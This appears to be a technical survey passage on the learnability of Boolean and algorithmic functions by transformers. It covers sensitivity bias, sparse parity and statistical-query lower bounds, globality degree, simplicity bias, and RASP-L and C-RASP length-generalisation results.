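Training may still find a function that random weights almost never compute. Gradient descent converges to the lowest point of a parabola, for example, even though a random guess will almost surely miss a single point. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that training differs from random sampling. They cite research that connects how well trained networks generalise to the volume of weights that fit the target function. This connection makes their result suggestive, but it doesn't prove that any function is unlearnable.

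Judging by trained networks, average sensitivity is a better guide to how hard a function is to learn than the number of strings with sensitivity 0. At 100 bits, average sensitivity is 1 for FIRST, 8 for MAJORITY and 100 for PARITY, which is consistent with the experiments. Counting strings of sensitivity 0 groups FIRST with PARITY, even though every network learned FIRST.

### Transformers compared with LSTMs

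If low-sensitivity bias is specific to transformers, other architectures should show less of it. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs. With weights drawn uniformly from a wide range, most transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity, while LSTMs varied much more. With the smaller random weights that practitioners use to start training, both architectures had low sensitivity, though transformers still had less.

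The difference remained after training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random yes-or-no labels. The labels followed no rule, so many functions fitted the data equally well. Both kinds of network started with functions of low sensitivity and moved to more sensitive ones as they fitted more labels. Once they had fitted every label, the transformers' functions were consistently less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

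The two architectures also had opposite strengths on 40-bit strings. With 30,000 training examples, LSTMs easily learned PARITY over all 40 bits, while transformers struggled. When the answer was the parity of only four of the bits, transformers learned the rule, but LSTMs memorised the training set and scored near 50% on new strings. Transformers still learned the four-bit rule when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs also learned majority votes among five bits and functions that copy a single bit when the strings were short, but their accuracy fell below 75% as the strings grew. Transformers stayed near perfect on both tasks.

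Functions of a few bits have low average sensitivity, and transformers are biased towards such functions, but Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that this bias doesn't directly explain the transformers' success. They also say they don't know why LSTMs overfit. The bias narrows the choice of functions, but a learner still has to find the four relevant bits among 40. In some experiments with strings of varying length, transformers and LSTMs performed similarly.

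The evidence from natural data is mixed. When Bhattamishra and colleagues trained networks to classify the sentiment of film reviews, transformers did not consistently learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs. However, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites work by Vasudeva and colleagues that studied sensitivity beyond Boolean functions and found that lower sensitivity is associated with greater robustness and flatter minima.

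### Noisy inputs and the wrong function

A bias towards low sensitivity can also lead a network to the wrong answer. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) flipped each bit of the training strings with probability p but kept the original labels. They then tested the trained networks on clean strings.

The best guess from a noisy string often differs from the true function. Take a function of three bits that returns yes only for 111, and let p be 25%. A learner that sees 111 should guess no, because the chance that the original string was also 111 is 0.75³, or about 42%. The best guess is also no for every other string, so it has a sensitivity of 0, while the true function has an average sensitivity of 0.75.

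PARITY is an exception. If each bit's chance p of being flipped is below 50%, an even number of flips is more likely than an odd number, so the best guess is the parity of the noisy string. Likewise, the best guess for a majority vote among an odd number of bits is the majority of the noisy bits. Transformers could learn sparse versions of both functions from noisy data. On majority votes among five bits out of 20 or 40, at moderate noise levels, the typical transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs.

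Most functions behave more like the three-bit example. For a random function of many bits, Peters and colleagues calculate that 20% noise reduces the average sensitivity of the best guess from about 50% of the number of bits to about 34%. They trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that each depended on only some of 10 bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, but usually gave wrong answers on clean ones when the best guess differed substantially from the true function. This experiment cannot isolate a bias towards low sensitivity, because the less sensitive function was also the more accurate one on noisy strings.

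Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a function where the two errors were nearly equal. They chose one that depends on eight bits and returns yes when exactly three or four of them are ones, and they set p to 20%. At that setting, the best guess is also yes when two are ones. Answering yes in that case too reduces the error on noisy strings by only about 0.4 percentage points, but it lowers the average sensitivity from 3.5 to 2.6. The transformers learned this less sensitive function. LSTMs also failed, but by memorising the training data.

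Peters and colleagues got transformers to learn the true function instead of a less sensitive one by adding a term to the training objective that penalised low sensitivity, though this worked only within a narrow range of penalty strengths. This is some of the best evidence that sensitivity affects what transformers learn, because the experiment changed the pressure towards sensitivity directly. Still, the less sensitive function was slightly more accurate, so even an unbiased learner with unlimited noisy data would have learned it.

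### Sensitivity and running time

A bias against high sensitivity is different from a bias against long computations. PARITY, for example, is highly sensitive but quick to compute. For an example of the reverse, suppose some problem takes 2^m steps on m bits, and a function solves it for the first √T bits of its input and ignores the rest. At most √T single-bit flips can change the answer, so the sharpness theorem doesn't imply that the function is hard to learn, but its running time is far above Davidovich and Ringel's limit.

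The bias against sensitive functions also differs from a bias against long programs. Hahn and Rofin illustrate this with a short procedure that computes PARITY from majority votes. For each 1 in the string, check whether more than half of all the ones appear at or before that position. The number of ones is odd exactly when most of these checks succeed. With three ones, the checks give no, yes, yes, which is a majority. With four, they give no, no, yes, yes, which is a tie. Transformers easily learn to take majorities and compare positions, but they struggle to learn the combined procedure, even though it is very short. Sensitivity explains the difference. For a string of length T, each vote contributes a factor of about √T to the sensitivity, and together they give T.

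Some of the tasks in Davidovich and Ringel's experiments could be hard for the same reason. Replacing one symbol in a grammatical string probably often makes it ungrammatical, so high sensitivity may have contributed to the network's failure to capture grammar recognition. Sensitivity is a less likely explanation for the shortest-path task, because moving a single point usually leaves the distance between two others unchanged.

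Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get transformers to generalise well when the answer was the parity of five bits out of 100. That function has an average sensitivity of 5, lower than the 8 of MAJORITY on strings of the same length, yet transformers learn MAJORITY perfectly.

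## How weak gradient signals block learning

Transformers struggle with the parity of five bits out of 100, and sensitivity doesn't explain why. The reason may be that gradient descent has too little information to work with. Training improves the weights in small steps, so it can find a procedure only if some partly correct version of it already does better than guessing. For some tasks no such version exists, and the early gradients contain almost no information about how to change the weights.

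### Finding a hidden parity and computing it

In k-sparse parity, the answer is the parity of k of the T input bits, and the learner has to work out which k. Suppose T is 100 and the relevant bits are 7, 20 and 64. A network that uses bits 7 and 20 but ignores bit 64 is right exactly half the time, because bit 64 reverses the answer on half of all strings. A network that uses bits 7, 20 and 65 is also right half the time, so finding two of the three bits gives no better accuracy than finding none. A majority vote among three hidden bits is much easier to learn, because each bit agrees with the answer 75% of the time and a learner can find them one by one.

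Computing the parity of k known bits takes k − 1 operations, so going from k = 3 to k = 10 raises the count from 2 to 9. But if the k bits are unknown and must be found among 100, the number of sets to search grows about a hundred million times, from 161,700 to about 1.7 × 10¹³.

Gradient training can fail even when there is enough data to identify the hidden set. Each labelled string rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 20 examples are usually enough to identify the right set for k = 3, and 50 for k = 10. A learner can find that set by solving linear equations, without trying every possibility. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) explains why gradient training is unlikely to work like this. Gradient training uses each example to adjust the weights and then moves on without explicitly storing it, and one example gives very little information about the hidden set. Solving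 linear equations also fails when some of the data are wrong, because the equations contradict one another. Peters and colleagues describe learning parities from noisy data as an intractable problem, so with noise the difficulty isn't limited to gradient descent.

### Statistical-query lower bounds

The statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993, makes this difficulty precise. For each query, the learner chooses a quantity computed from an input and its label, and receives only the average of that quantity over all examples, with an error of up to τ. Gradient descent roughly fits this model, because a gradient is a list of such averages, one for each weight.

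Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated, like perpendicular vectors. For a query with values between −1 and 1, the squared correlations with all the candidate parities therefore add up to at most 1, just as the squared components of a vector add up to its squared length. This means at most 1/τ² candidates can shift the answer by more than τ. For all the others, the learner may get the same answer it would get if the labels were coin flips, so one query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates.

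An average over B examples has a random error of about 1/√B, so a query that uses B examples rules out roughly B sets. Replacing τ with 1/√B is a standard heuristic and not part of the proof, which allows worst-case errors. With 1,000 examples per query, the bound is about 160 queries for k = 3 and 17 billion for k = 10. Each gradient gives a network with a million weights a million averages, so the bound alone would allow it to find ten bits in about 17,000 steps. But the averages in a gradient are not chosen to test different sets, so real training may take much longer.

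*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) measured how close real training comes to this limit. On strings of up to 30 bits, with up to four relevant bits, several kinds of network learned the parity in about T^O(k) steps, where T is the string length and k is the number of relevant bits. The exponent grows at most in proportion to k, and the lower bound has the same form. Transformers also learned the parity, though less reliably than some simpler networks, and on longer strings the number of steps grew faster.

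In these experiments the error stayed near 50% for most of training and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the weights made steady progress while the error stayed flat, which suggests that the network was not just searching at random until it happened on the right set.

A single neuron shows how. Write the bits as 1 and −1, so that a parity is a product of bits, and take a neuron that switches on when more than half of its inputs are 1. Up to a constant, the first gradient for the weight on bit i is the average of

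(label) × (bit i) × (1 if the neuron is on, 0 if it is off)

When k is 4, a relevant bit i appears twice in this product and cancels, leaving a product of three bits, while an irrelevant bit leaves a product of five. The neuron's majority vote correlates very weakly with products of three bits and even more weakly with products of five. For 101 bits, the two averages have magnitudes of about 0.0004 and 0.00001. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. It identifies the relevant bits, but the batch needs about three million examples before the random error in the first average shrinks to the size of the average itself. For k = 10, it needs about 200 trillion.

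Training can build up this signal over many small steps instead of getting it from one enormous batch. The proofs in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* cover simplified networks, such as two-layer networks with suitable starting weights, not transformers.

The lower bound applies to a learner that must handle every possible hidden set. *The subset parity learning problem*, an explanatory forum post, points out that one can design an algorithm that learns any single fixed set, for instance by building that set into it. Full PARITY, which uses every bit, has only one candidate set, so this bound doesn't explain why transformers fail on it.

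### Globality degree and the cycle task

To cover the many other tasks that also have a single fixed rule, *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines a task's globality degree. This is the smallest number of input positions that together give a usable hint about the answer to someone who already knows how often each token occurs in the whole input. A hint is usable if its mutual information with the answer (how much it reduces uncertainty about the answer) is at least 1/T^c for some constant c. A weaker hint would take too many examples to detect.

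MAJORITY depends only on the token counts. In the induction task that Davidovich and Ringel's network learned, two neighbouring positions are enough to provide a small but usable signal, because they contain the trigger and the token after it with a probability of about 2/T. A k-sparse parity has a globality degree of k for k ≤ T/2, because any k − 1 bits are independent of the answer.

Abbe and colleagues' main example is the cycle task. The input lists the edges of a graph with 2n nodes in random order and names two of the nodes. Half the time, the graph is a single cycle of length 2n, and the two named nodes are n steps apart. Otherwise, it consists of two separate cycles of length n, with one of the named nodes in each. The network has to decide whether a path joins the two named nodes.

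With n = 3, the graph is either a hexagon or two triangles. Two edges aren't enough to distinguish the cases, because it takes three to close a triangle or to connect the two named nodes of the hexagon. In general, any n − 1 edges have the same distribution in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. Counting neighbours doesn't help, because every node has two neighbours in both cases. Yet an ordinary computer can solve the task in time proportional to n by following the edges from one of the named nodes.

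Abbe and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on 512 new graphs at every training step. The number of training steps needed to reach 95% accuracy grew roughly exponentially with n. The smallest network, which had six layers, failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps for n = 7 and above. At n = 7, its training included about 51 million graphs, each with only 14 nodes. As in Saparov and colleagues' search experiments, too few layers is an unlikely cause, because six layers could cover 64 steps through a graph.

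A network trained on random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 one-way edges reached about 80% accuracy after only 2,000 training steps by learning a shortcut. The shortcut is to answer "no path" if the start has no outgoing edge or the goal has no incoming one, and "path" otherwise, which is right about 82% of the time. The network's answers closely matched this rule, and it did no better than chance on graphs made of cycles, even when the start and goal were only two steps apart. The random graphs had a low globality degree because the edges at the start and goal gave a good hint about whether a path existed.

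### What Abbe and colleagues proved

The general conjecture is that a transformer of reasonable size, starting from random weights, can efficiently learn to do at least slightly better than guessing if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. One direction, that learning fails when globality is high, has been proved for a variant of the cycle task.

In the variant, each of n levels has three nodes, a, b and c. Three edges connect them to the three nodes of the next level in a random order, and the last level connects back to the first. The edges form either three cycles of length n or one cycle of length 3n. The single cycle occurs two thirds of the time, and someone who knows the connections at every level but one still cannot do better than always guess "one cycle".

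The proof uses a statistical-query argument. Swapping blocks of the input leaves the overall distribution of inputs unchanged but turns the correct rule into a different one, and most pairs of these rules are nearly uncorrelated. A network with random weights is not biased toward the correct rule over the scrambled ones, so the gradient carries almost no information about which rule is correct. The theorem assumes random positional encodings, attention in both directions, and gradients averaged over the whole distribution with limited precision or added noise. Abbe and colleagues note that other choices could make some tasks easier. For example, a positional encoding that marked the relevant bits would probably let a transformer learn their parity. Theorists have also constructed specially designed networks whose gradient training can emulate any efficient learning algorithm, so the barrier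 cannot apply to all networks.

The other half of the conjecture, that constant globality is enough, remains unproved, and full PARITY is a difficult case for it. The number of ones determines the answer, so the globality degree is as low as possible, and Abbe and colleagues expect that some ordinary transformer can learn it. Transformers' failures on PARITY in practice fit Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity argument better. Even if the conjecture is true, low globality would guarantee only slightly better results than guessing. That falls far short of algorithmic capture, so the conjecture leaves open whether a network will progress from a shortcut to the real procedure.

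### More data and slower learning

Weak gradients may also explain why transformers in one experiment got worse at learning parities when given more training data. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons, feed-forward networks without attention, on parities in which half of the bits were relevant. With 8,000 training examples, both reliably learned the parity on strings of up to 16 bits. There are 65,536 strings of 16 bits, so the networks had learned the rule and not just memorised the answers. With ten times as many examples, the perceptrons learned the parity on 22 bits, but the transformers did worse than before.

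The table shows the transformer's accuracy on 18-bit strings. In the first two columns of results, every network trained for up to 10,000 steps. In the last column, the number of steps grew in proportion to the number of examples.

| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Accuracy on new strings, 10,000 steps | Accuracy on new strings, steps in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 49.4% |
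| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% |
| 240,000 | Not reported | Not reported | 100% |
| New ones at every step | 50.0% | 50.0% | Not applicable |

With 2,400 examples, the transformer memorised its training data. With 80,000, it could not fit even the training data in 10,000 steps, but it learned the rule perfectly in 100,000 steps, so the extra data slowed learning without preventing it. On 22-bit strings, training for ten times as long did not fully make up for having ten times as many examples. Training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples and 77.1% with 240,000.

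In principle, more examples make the relevant bits easier to identify, so the problem must lie in the optimisation. Paren suggests that attention can find these bits quickly when the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio is high enough, and that this ratio falls as the data become more varied. That would fit the rest of the evidence, but Paren did not measure the gradients.

Other experiments mislabelled some of the examples. The transformers were less affected by these errors, which the perceptrons tended to memorise, but the perceptrons did better on long strings. When the strings contained five short parities that matched the label 60% of the time and one longer parity that always matched it, switching from 8,000 examples to an unlimited supply helped the perceptrons but often hurt the transformers. It is unclear how much of this is due to attention, because the transformers had about 35 times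 as many parameters at the same width setting, and the two kinds of network also differed in learning rate and regularisation.

### Language models learn interactions among few tokens first

If gradient training depends on hints from small groups of tokens, models of ordinary text should learn relationships among few tokens before relationships among many. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) tested this on Wikipedia text in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. In a two-token interaction, one word makes another more or less likely regardless of the other words. In a three-token interaction, two words affect a third in a way that appears only when they are combined. "Not" and "bad" together, for example, suggest a different next word than either does alone.

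Rende and colleagues first made artificial copies of the text, called clones, that keep only interactions among up to a chosen number of tokens. To make a clone, they sampled text from a trained transformer whose attention weights depend on the tokens' positions but not on the tokens themselves, and whose layers square their inputs. With L layers, this transformer can represent interactions among at most 2^(L−1) + 1 tokens, so one layer handles two tokens, two layers three, and three layers five.

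They then trained a standard four-layer transformer to fill in missing words in the real text, and tested it on the clones as it learned. For about the first 20 passes through the data, its error was similar on all the clones. The error stopped improving after about 60 passes on the clones with only small interactions, but kept falling on those with larger interactions. Transformers also learned small interactions first in experiments on children's stories and with next-word prediction.

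The stages were clearer when Rende and colleagues trained a three-layer version of the special transformer on synthetic sequences of 20 tokens, with interactions among four tokens at a time. The model's error levelled off near the best value possible with two-token interactions, then near the best value with three, before reaching the best value with four. The model could improve in stages because the smaller interactions gave an imperfect but useful approximation, which hidden parity doesn't offer. The experiments on text show the order in which a model learns, but not that a large interaction would be unlearnable without smaller ones to build on.

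### What gradient training provably learns

Proofs that training succeeds tend to involve tasks with useful intermediate signals. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher*, studied rules that average the tokens at certain fixed positions and then apply a simple transformation. Examples include a convolutional layer with average pooling and a graph network layer in which every node has the same number of neighbours. A one-layer transformer learns both which positions matter and what the transformation is, and its remaining error falls in proportion to 1/(number of steps). Each relevant token affects the output by itself, so the gradient contains a separate signal for each one. The proof assumes random Gaussian inputs, unlimited data, and attention scores that depend only on position.

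Training can also lack a signal because the answer hardly ever changes. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers the AND of many hidden bits, which is 1 only when all of them are 1. It proves that a single attention head can identify the bits in one gradient step if training reveals the products of pairs of bits, but not from the final answers alone. This result is about identifying the relevant bits rather than predicting the answer. The AND of 50 random bits is 1 on only about one string in 10¹⁵, so a network that always outputs 0 is almost never wrong.

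Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) study a more demanding task in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. The network has to follow one of N items through a series of rearrangements. Half of the rearrangements appear in the input, and the other half are fixed rules that the network has to learn. Wang and colleagues compare this to answering "On what day does John play?" after reading that John plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday. The reader has to know already that quarterbacks play football.

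With k rearrangements of each kind, log₂ k + 1 layers are enough, or five for k = 16. Wang and colleagues prove that if all the training examples use the full k, a statistical-query learner needs either a number of queries or a level of precision that grows exponentially with k, because, much as with parity, partial solutions are uncorrelated with the final answer. If training also includes problems with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps, gradient descent learns the task from on the order of k⁴N⁶ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling k multiplies that number by 16, whereas it would square an exponential bound.

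The proof uses a simplified transformer with no feed-forward networks and with value matrices already in the right form, so training only has to determine where each token should attend and how to read off the answer. But a standard transformer behaved the same way. It learned the four-step task when its 100,000 training examples also included one-step and two-step problems, but not from four-step examples alone. The function was the same in both cases, so its running time and sensitivity cannot explain the difference.

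Written intermediate steps can supply the missing signal for hidden parities. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that with these steps, reinforcement learning finds all the relevant bits at the same time, while training on worked examples finds them step by step. The network may not need to keep writing the steps out. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn to compute hidden parities internally after training with intermediate steps, even though learning them directly is hard in the statistical-query model.

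## The preference for short programs

Weak gradients can explain why training sometimes fails to find a solution, but not which solution it finds when several fit the data. One common proposal is that training tends to find the solution with the shortest description. This preference would help with length generalization, because one rule that works at every length usually takes less space to write down than a separate rule for each length. It might also steer training away from slow algorithms, depending on the language used to write the descriptions.

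### Random weights and simple functions

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Most strings of a million bits have no program much shorter than the string. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so researchers estimate it with compression methods such as Lempel-Ziv, which counts the distinct patterns in a string.

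A yes-or-no function of n bits can also be written as a string, by listing its answers to all 2^n inputs in a fixed order. A neural network then becomes a map that turns a list of weights into a string of answers. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, studied how often random inputs to such maps produce a given output x. They derived the approximate bound

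P(x) ≲ 2^(−a·K(x) − b)

where K(x) is the estimated complexity of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on x. The most probable outputs must therefore be simple, and complex outputs must be exponentially rare.

Outputs that the map produces often must have short descriptions. Anyone who knows the map can run it on every input, record how often each output occurs, and give short code words to common outputs and longer ones to rare outputs. In an efficient code, an output with probability P gets a code word of about 1 − log₂P bits, which is 11 bits for an output that occurs once in 1,000 inputs. The code word and the procedure for building the code together form a program for the output, so the output's complexity cannot be much greater than the length of its code word. If an output's shortest description takes 50 bits, its probability is therefore at most about 2^−49,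 or one in 560 trillion, ignoring the fixed length of the procedure.

That fixed length is negligible only if the map is simple. Dingle and colleagues also tried a map that multiplies its input by a large table of random numbers and keeps only the signs. Some outputs were much more common than others, but they weren't the simple ones. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued that the map for neural networks is simple. It reads the list of weights, puts them into the architecture and evaluates the network on every input. The description of this procedure stays short even when the list of answers is very long.

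The bound is only an upper limit, so simple functions can be rare too. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs with probabilities far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are simple, so these outputs can account for only a small part of the total probability. PARITY seems to be a simple but rare function for transformers. A very short program can print its list of answers, yet Kövér and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely fails to compute PARITY on long enough strings.

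In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether the bias of random weights towards simple functions affects what training finds. They used feed-forward networks without attention on strings of seven bits. There are 128 such strings and 2^128 yes-or-no functions of them. The researchers weakened the bias towards simplicity, without changing the architecture, by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution. They trained the networks on 64 of the strings and tested them on the other 64. Networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors when the true function was simple, but both kinds did poorly when it was complex.

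Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so random weights still produce mostly complex functions unless the probability of each function halves at the same rate. In the networks with the stronger bias, the two effects almost cancelled, and random weights produced functions at each level of complexity about equally often.

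Mingard and colleagues also predicted fairly well how complex the trained networks' functions would be, using how often random weights produce functions of each complexity and how well those functions fit the data. Results were similar for images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, where weakening the bias again increased errors on new images. These results suggest that a bias toward simple functions affects which functions networks learn, but the networks were not transformers. The inputs also had a fixed size, so the experiments cannot show whether training favors algorithms whose running time grows slowly with T.

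### Short programs that run for a long time

Exhaustive search takes only a short program. This one checks whether some of T whole numbers add up to a given target:

```
for every subset of the numbers:
    if the subset adds up to the target, answer yes
answer no
```

With 10 numbers, an exhaustive search checks at most 1,024 subsets. With 100 numbers, it may have to check about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take around 40 trillion years at a billion subsets per second.

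Although this particular problem may have a much faster method, the time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems have short programs but no fast ones. One example is deciding whether a given program of length T stops within 2^T steps. A function can also be fast to compute without having a short program. If we choose a one-bit answer at random for each 20-bit input, describing the resulting function will almost certainly take about a million bits, but a computer that stores the answers can look one up in about 20 steps.

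A bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity therefore does not penalize slow algorithms. A learner with only this bias would favor exhaustive search and a single pass over the input equally if the two programs were the same length. A transformer cannot carry out exhaustive search in one forward pass, so Kolmogorov complexity ignores a limit that affects what a transformer can learn. A more suitable measure would use a programming language with the same limits as the transformer.

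### RASP-L

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, restricted it to operations that they expected transformers to learn easily, calling the result RASP-L. A RASP-L program is a fixed list of lines without loops or branches, and it runs on inputs of any length. Some lines apply the same operation to every token separately, as a feed-forward layer does. Others imitate attention. For each position, they compare that position and the ones before it against a condition, select those that meet it, and take the mean, minimum or maximum of their values. Each line needs at most one transformer layer.

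Sorting a list without repeats takes one line:

```
kqv(x, x, x, greater_than, reduction = min)
```

The function kqv takes lists of keys, queries and values, all of which are the sequence x in this program. At each position, it selects the tokens so far that are greater than the current one and returns the smallest of them. If the input is 4, 12, 3, 7 followed by a separator whose code is lower than any number, the smallest token greater than the separator is 3, so the program outputs 3. Once 3 is added to the sequence, the next output is 4, then 7, then 12. Nothing is greater than 12, so the program then returns a default value, which can mark the end. Sorting a list with repeats, like those in one of Davidovich and Ringel's experiments, needs a longer program, because this one would skip the second copy of a number.

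Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer that has mastered a task at its training lengths is likely to succeed on longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The conjecture also requires training data varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits the data but fails on longer inputs. They offer the conjecture to predict results, and do not claim that the trained weights resemble a translation of the program.

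PARITY has no short program in RASP-L because of two restrictions. Ordinary values must be whole numbers that fit in eight bits. Positions and counts can be larger, but a program can only compare them or change them by one, because positional encodings that support arithmetic on 20 positions may not support it on 50. Updating a running answer at each token would require a loop, which RASP-L doesn't have. A program also can't count the ones and check whether the count is odd, because it can't divide a count by 2. For the same reason, it can't use Hahn and Rofin's short procedure based on majority votes, which compares counts with half the total.

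Ordinary addition has similar problems. In 54 + 37 = 91, the network has to write the 9 first, although it depends on the carry from 4 + 7. It also has to find the matching digits of the two numbers, whose positions vary with the numbers' lengths. Zhou and colleagues removed both obstacles by reversing the answer and putting a label before each digit, so that the sum becomes a5b4 + a3b7 = b1a9. The network can then find matching digits by searching for their label, and each carry depends only on the digits it has just handled.

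They trained small transformers of two to six layers on these and other tasks, usually with 20 runs per setting.

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Longest training inputs | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | 60 | Nearly perfect up to 150 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | 10 | About 50% correct at 60 |
| Copying a string without repeats | Yes | 40 | Perfect at 50 |
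| Sorting a list without repeats | Yes | 35 | Mostly correct at 50 |
| Copying a string of two symbols | No | Various | Failed |
| PARITY | No | Various | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |
| Ordinary addition | No | Various | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |
| Reversed addition with labels | Yes | Over 40 digits | Most runs perfect at 50 digits |

The conjecture also predicted some finer differences. Addition with labels but in the usual digit order has a RASP-L program, though a much longer one. Networks trained on it could handle longer random numbers, but not 50-digit sums in which the carry passes through every digit, as it does in 381 + 619. They succeeded on those once their training data included more long carries. PARITY became learnable when the network wrote down the running answer as a chain of thought.

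In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on data that fit two rules. The true rule was that the answer is yes only if all 20 bits are 1, but the last five bits were always 1 in training, so a network could ignore them. The network was then tested on strings whose only zero was among those five bits, and it was right every time. A one-line RASP-L program searches the whole string for a zero, and ignoring the last five bits would take extra instructions. The network therefore learned the shorter program, even though checking only the first 15 bits would take fewer steps on an ordinary computer. But a preference for low sensitivity would give the same result, because the rule for all 20 bits has an average sensitivity of about 0.00004, compared with 0.0009 for the rule that ignores five of them.

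The conjecture is somewhat circular, because Zhou and colleagues designed RASP-L to leave out operations that are hard to learn. Earlier work had already found that reversed addition is easier. There is also no reliable way to find the shortest program for a task, so failing to find a short one may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough.

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a RASP-L program limits its running time. Each line compares at most T² pairs of tokens, so a 10-line program takes on the order of 10·T² steps to produce a token. Zhou and colleagues point out that programs without minimums or maximums need only about T steps. A preference for short RASP-L programs would therefore look like a bias against slow algorithms, since slow algorithms have no RASP-L program. The preference and the bias still differ, because PARITY is fast on an ordinary computer but has no short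 RASP-L program.

### C-RASP and the idealised learner

Theorists have since turned to a related language called C-RASP, which has simpler rules and is easier to prove things about. Its basic operation, written #[φ], counts the positions in a string, up to and including the current one, where the condition φ is true. A program can add and subtract counts, multiply them by fixed whole numbers, compare the result with a constant, and combine such comparisons with "and" and "not". It accepts a string if its final condition is true at the last position.

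The following program recognises balanced brackets, where "a" stands for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. It simplifies an example from *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026).

1. A position is *fine* if #[a] − #[b] ≥ 0.
2. Accept if #[not *fine*] = 0 and #[a] = #[b].

For the string abba, the running difference between the counts is 1, 0, −1 and 0. The totals match at the end, but the program rejects the string because the third position closes a bracket that was never opened. The program has depth two because it counts positions that it has classified by counting. C-RASP cannot express PARITY, because comparing sums of counts doesn't determine whether a count is odd.

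In 2025, Huang and colleagues proved a version of the RASP-L conjecture for an idealised learner, which sees the correct answer for every string up to some length and picks the simplest transformer that gets them all right. They showed that if a C-RASP program can solve the task, the learner's choice is correct at every length once the training strings are long enough. Learners of this kind succeed, as E. Mark Gold explained in 1967, because only finitely many candidates are simpler than the simplest correct one, and each of them makes a mistake on some string. Once the training strings are long enough to include all those mistakes, the learner rules out those candidates and picks a correct one.

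Gradient descent works very differently from the idealised learner. It trains on a tiny sample of the about two quadrillion bit strings of up to 50 bits. It never compares all the candidates that fit the data to choose the simplest, and on PARITY it can fail to fit the data at all. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues argue that if generalisation is hard for the idealised learner, it should be even harder for gradient descent on limited data. Their argument is a good reason to take negative results about the learner seriously, but it doesn't extend Huang and colleagues' positive guarantee to real training.

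The guarantee also depends on how the learner measures simplicity. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) studied a similar learner that picks the finite automaton with the fewest states. They proved that it can learn any automaton with c states from all strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols. For PARITY, which has a two-state automaton, the seven strings of up to two bits, including the empty string, are enough. Zhou and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks generalise in length on such tasks because they can easily represent automata. If so, transformers and recurrent networks may both favour procedures with short descriptions, but in different description languages.

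### How long the training strings must be

Huang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't specify how long the training strings must be. If they must be a billion tokens long, a transformer could satisfy the theorem and still never generalise in practice. Chen, Ma and Li therefore asked whether one can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program. They found that for C-RASP programs of depth one, the required length grows at most with the square of the largest constant in the program. They also found a bound for some programs of depth two.

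In general, though, we cannot calculate how long the training strings must be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved this using a classical problem about equations such as x·y = z, in which all the unknowns are whole numbers. For any system of these equations, they construct a C-RASP program of depth two that accepts a string only if the numbers of x's, y's and z's in it solve the system. The program accepts some string exactly when the system has a solution. If we could calculate the required length, we could test every string up to that length to find out whether the program ever accepts one, and therefore whether the system has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can determine this for every system.

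The required length of the training strings therefore grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. This is the worst case for each program size, and the programs in the proof encode arbitrarily hard equations. In practice, transformers often generalise from short training strings, and the result doesn't imply that learning to sort or to recognise balanced brackets requires very long ones.

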